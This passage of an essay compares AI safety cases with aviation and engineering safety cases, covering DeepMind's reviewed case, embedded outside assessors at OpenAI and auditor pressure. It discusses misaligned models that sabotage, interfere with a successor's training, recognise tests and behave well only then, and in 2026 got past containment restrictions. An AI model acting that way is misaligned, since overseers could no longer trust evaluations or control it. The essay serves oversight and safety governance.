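The history of human employees is also weaker evidence than it seems. Most employees never try to sabotage their company, so their good behaviour says little about whether oversight would have stopped them. DeepMind assumed a misaligned model, and the fair comparison is with employees who did try. Suppose that there had been 20 of them and that oversight had stopped every one (an invented figure). By the exact equation behind the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

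1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 14%.

### Research paper or basis for a decision

All this matters most if DeepMind used the safety case to decide whether to deploy the model, which it may not have done. DeepMind cited the safety case in the document it published about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also described its work on misalignment as exploratory. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues could not tell whether the case had informed the deployment decision or was only research, and they judged it by the standard for a case that informs such a decision.

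If the safety case was research, DeepMind had no duty to supply a hazard log or a full description of the system, and publishing an argument with known gaps was useful. The reviewers thought the gaps reflected the state of the field and praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit. But if nobody used the safety case to make a decision, it cannot have caused or prevented a bad one, and readers still do not know what argument, if any, DeepMind relied on when it let its staff use the model.

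### Authorship, paperwork and inherited claims

AI developers write their own safety cases, choose most of the tests, and decide whether the result is good enough. As with BAE Systems and Boeing, this leaves room for honest bias and concealment. OpenAI's dissent report could reduce the bias. It does less against concealment, because its writer can only use what colleagues reveal and depends on the same employer for pay and promotion.

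Feakins and colleagues object that, in most proposals for AI safety cases, developers make the case only after a model is finished, by testing it and arguing that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. They say aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because test aircraft don't crash. They warn that AI developers could slip into the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave criticised.

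DeepMind's safety case does not fit that description well, because it was clear and included new tests, which DeepMind made public so that others could use them. The warning applies better to future cases that companies might produce by filling in a template, if regulators or customers begin to ask for them. Habli, who co-wrote this critique, has also called the evidence for safety cases weak, so he is not an uncritical defender of the method. OpenAI plans to require a safety case before training continues, which partly meets the objection because a team can still change a model that it is training.

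The problem of inherited claims has already appeared in frontier AI. Under DeepMind's policy, if a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous ability, the company assumes that the models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either. Boeing similarly carried over its assumptions about pilots to the 737 MAX. Developers need some such rule because they cannot repeat every test after every change, but whether it is safe depends on how fast the models improve.

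Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 50% of a set of tasks, and scores double every four months. An alert at 25% then gives four months of warning. If models are tested every four months and a new training method makes scores double every two months, a model just under the alert at one test would reach the dangerous level about halfway to the next. These figures are invented, but companies do try to speed up this kind of progress. Boeing never had a commercial reason to make its angle sensors less reliable, but AI companies have one to improve abilities that would help an agent scheme, because an agent that understands its situation and plans well is more useful to customers.

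### Release pressure and accepted anomalies

Outside reviewers and the companies describe strong pressure to keep going. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had paused some work and Anthropic had slowed some releases or limited them to selected partners, but neither was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. This may be true, but Anthropic has an interest in the claim, so someone outside the company would have to check it.

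Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers requiring companies to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He expects that the auditors would gradually give in to pressure. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a highly capable model is safe, so the auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements, and the companies would continue "dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If auditors correctly reject a dangerous model 80% of the time, and companies submit ten such models over several years, the chance that the auditors stop all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

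This is a prediction, not a record of what auditors have done. Safety regulators in nuclear power and offshore drilling also face commercial pressure, and the good ones sometimes say no. But they have legal powers that most people now assessing AI companies lack.

Signs of trouble are no longer rare in frontier AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* included six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI published these reports voluntarily, which is encouraging, whereas NASA's managers kept most of their doubts about the booster seals in internal files. But frequent reports can make anomalies seem routine, which is how normalization of deviance begins.

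OpenAI's training guidelines set one stopping rule in advance, which pauses a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. But a tired engineer could acknowledge the alert with a click, without resolving it, and the run would continue. A stronger rule would keep the run paused until someone had explained the behaviour that triggered the alert and a second person had agreed with the explanation.

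OpenAI has sometimes responded well. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by its own staff exposed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from what it had learned. This resembles the way NASA's engineers treated failures of the shuttle's main engines.

In 2026 some models also got past the restrictions meant to contain them during development. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's obligations as a former nonprofit, questioned how quickly OpenAI had resumed training and testing the same models after only partly fixing the problem. The group is not neutral, but its question is the right one because schedule pressure usually causes harm by influencing the decision to restart.

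### What outside assessors may see and publish

Outsiders have usually tested a model just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. A misaligned model could do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone. Apollo Research tests models for scheming and would benefit from more external testing, but its reasoning is consistent with the earlier accidents. QinetiQ did not read the manufacturer's reports on the Nimrod, and reading them would not have revealed the gaps in the aircraft's insulation.

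METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. It completed one review in October 2025 and another, of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. The team that examined DeepMind's safety case called these reviews the closest comparison to its own work, but noted that its contact with DeepMind had been limited.

OpenAI has now let some assessors into the company. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four of them: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, sets out the terms of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour.

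| Question | Terms for Transluce |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment |
| Who chooses the people? | Transluce, but OpenAI must approve them |
| What can they see? | Some models, including at least one used only internally, the models' written reasoning, selected tests, and safety case documents |
| Who decides on further access? | OpenAI, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
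| What can they publish? | Their own report on released models, after OpenAI has had the chance to request redactions |
| Who hears their objections? | OpenAI's managers, then the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

These terms are better than those of many earlier reviewers. QinetiQ depended on its customer for fees, and the assessor on the Cambrian railway line did not know what evidence it was missing. Transluce can at least tell the public when a refusal affected its conclusions. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so OpenAI's managers cannot keep unfavorable findings from the board.

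The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research argues that outside testing has been weakest for those models. A reader of the public report could learn that a released model behaves well without learning that a stronger internal model does not. The published terms also don't give Transluce any power to stop a training run or a release.

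Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the pilot fell short of the promise, which Altman had made after a similar pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the shortfall may be temporary.

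Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice this from the models' reasoning. Apollo may also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If all six work full time, they will spend 24 person-months, six times as much as the outside team that reviewed DeepMind's argument.

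### Where the comparison weakens

AI developers replace their models within months, whereas the Nimrod flew for decades and engineers had years to assess it properly. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took three months and appeared almost a year after the case, whose argument DeepMind expected to hold for four months. Even if the review had begun on the day the case was published, it would have used up most of that period. Reviewers could work faster if they followed the model's development from the start, which is another argument for placing them inside the company. They could also review the parts that change slowly, such as the monitoring system, and check only the new evidence for each model.

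Tests are also harder to rely on. A fuel coupling leaks at the same rate whether or not an inspector is present, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 real tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, 300 tests have a

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26%

chance of revealing the problem. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, only 30 tests count, and the chance falls to 3%. Meanwhile a company whose staff give the model a million tasks a day would get 1,000 dangerous actions daily. The figures are invented, but they show why a clean set of tests says less about an AI model than about a machine part. Evidence from monitoring real use can fill some of the gap, provided that the monitors work.

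Frontier AI also has little accident history. Aviation engineers can learn from thousands of crashes, whereas DeepMind had to support its claim about situational awareness with papers about what might happen. The reviewers did not think these papers supported the threshold DeepMind had chosen. The reports of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI has begun to publish could start to provide such a history, especially if other developers do the same.

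Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and describing the environment in which people will use it. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Long, a doctoral student among York's safety researchers, argues that doing this for a highly capable AI system quickly raises unsolved scientific questions. The heater firm can limit its claim to ventilated workshops, but it is much harder to say where people will use a general-purpose model, or whether the tools and data it can reach are part of the system.

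Feakins and colleagues answer that novelty is no reason to abandon established methods. A safety case requires the developer to state what could go wrong, what is supposed to prevent it and what evidence there is that this will work, and to keep revising the answers. It does not require a long accident record or a fixed design. On this view, a new kind of system needs a safety case more than a familiar one does.

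The review of DeepMind's argument partly supports this reply. Because DeepMind had written down its claim about human oversight, six outsiders could see that it rested on one paragraph and find a counterexample. A table of test scores would not have exposed this weakness. But the review also found that the argument was not strong enough to justify a high-risk deployment, and nobody has yet published one that clearly is.

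Being able to criticise an argument is different from being able to approve a system based on it. Westover accepts that risk assessment is useful but does not want the pace of development to depend on it yet. He would start with fixed limits, such as a six-month wait before a company may use a new model for AI research. Such a limit would be crude and would delay safe models along with dangerous ones, but it would be easy to check. Borthwick wanted two tested barriers in every oil well, in addition to a safety case, for the same reason. AI companies and regulators could do the same, with a few fixed limits that hold however persuasive the argument is and a safety case for the hazards those limits do not cover.
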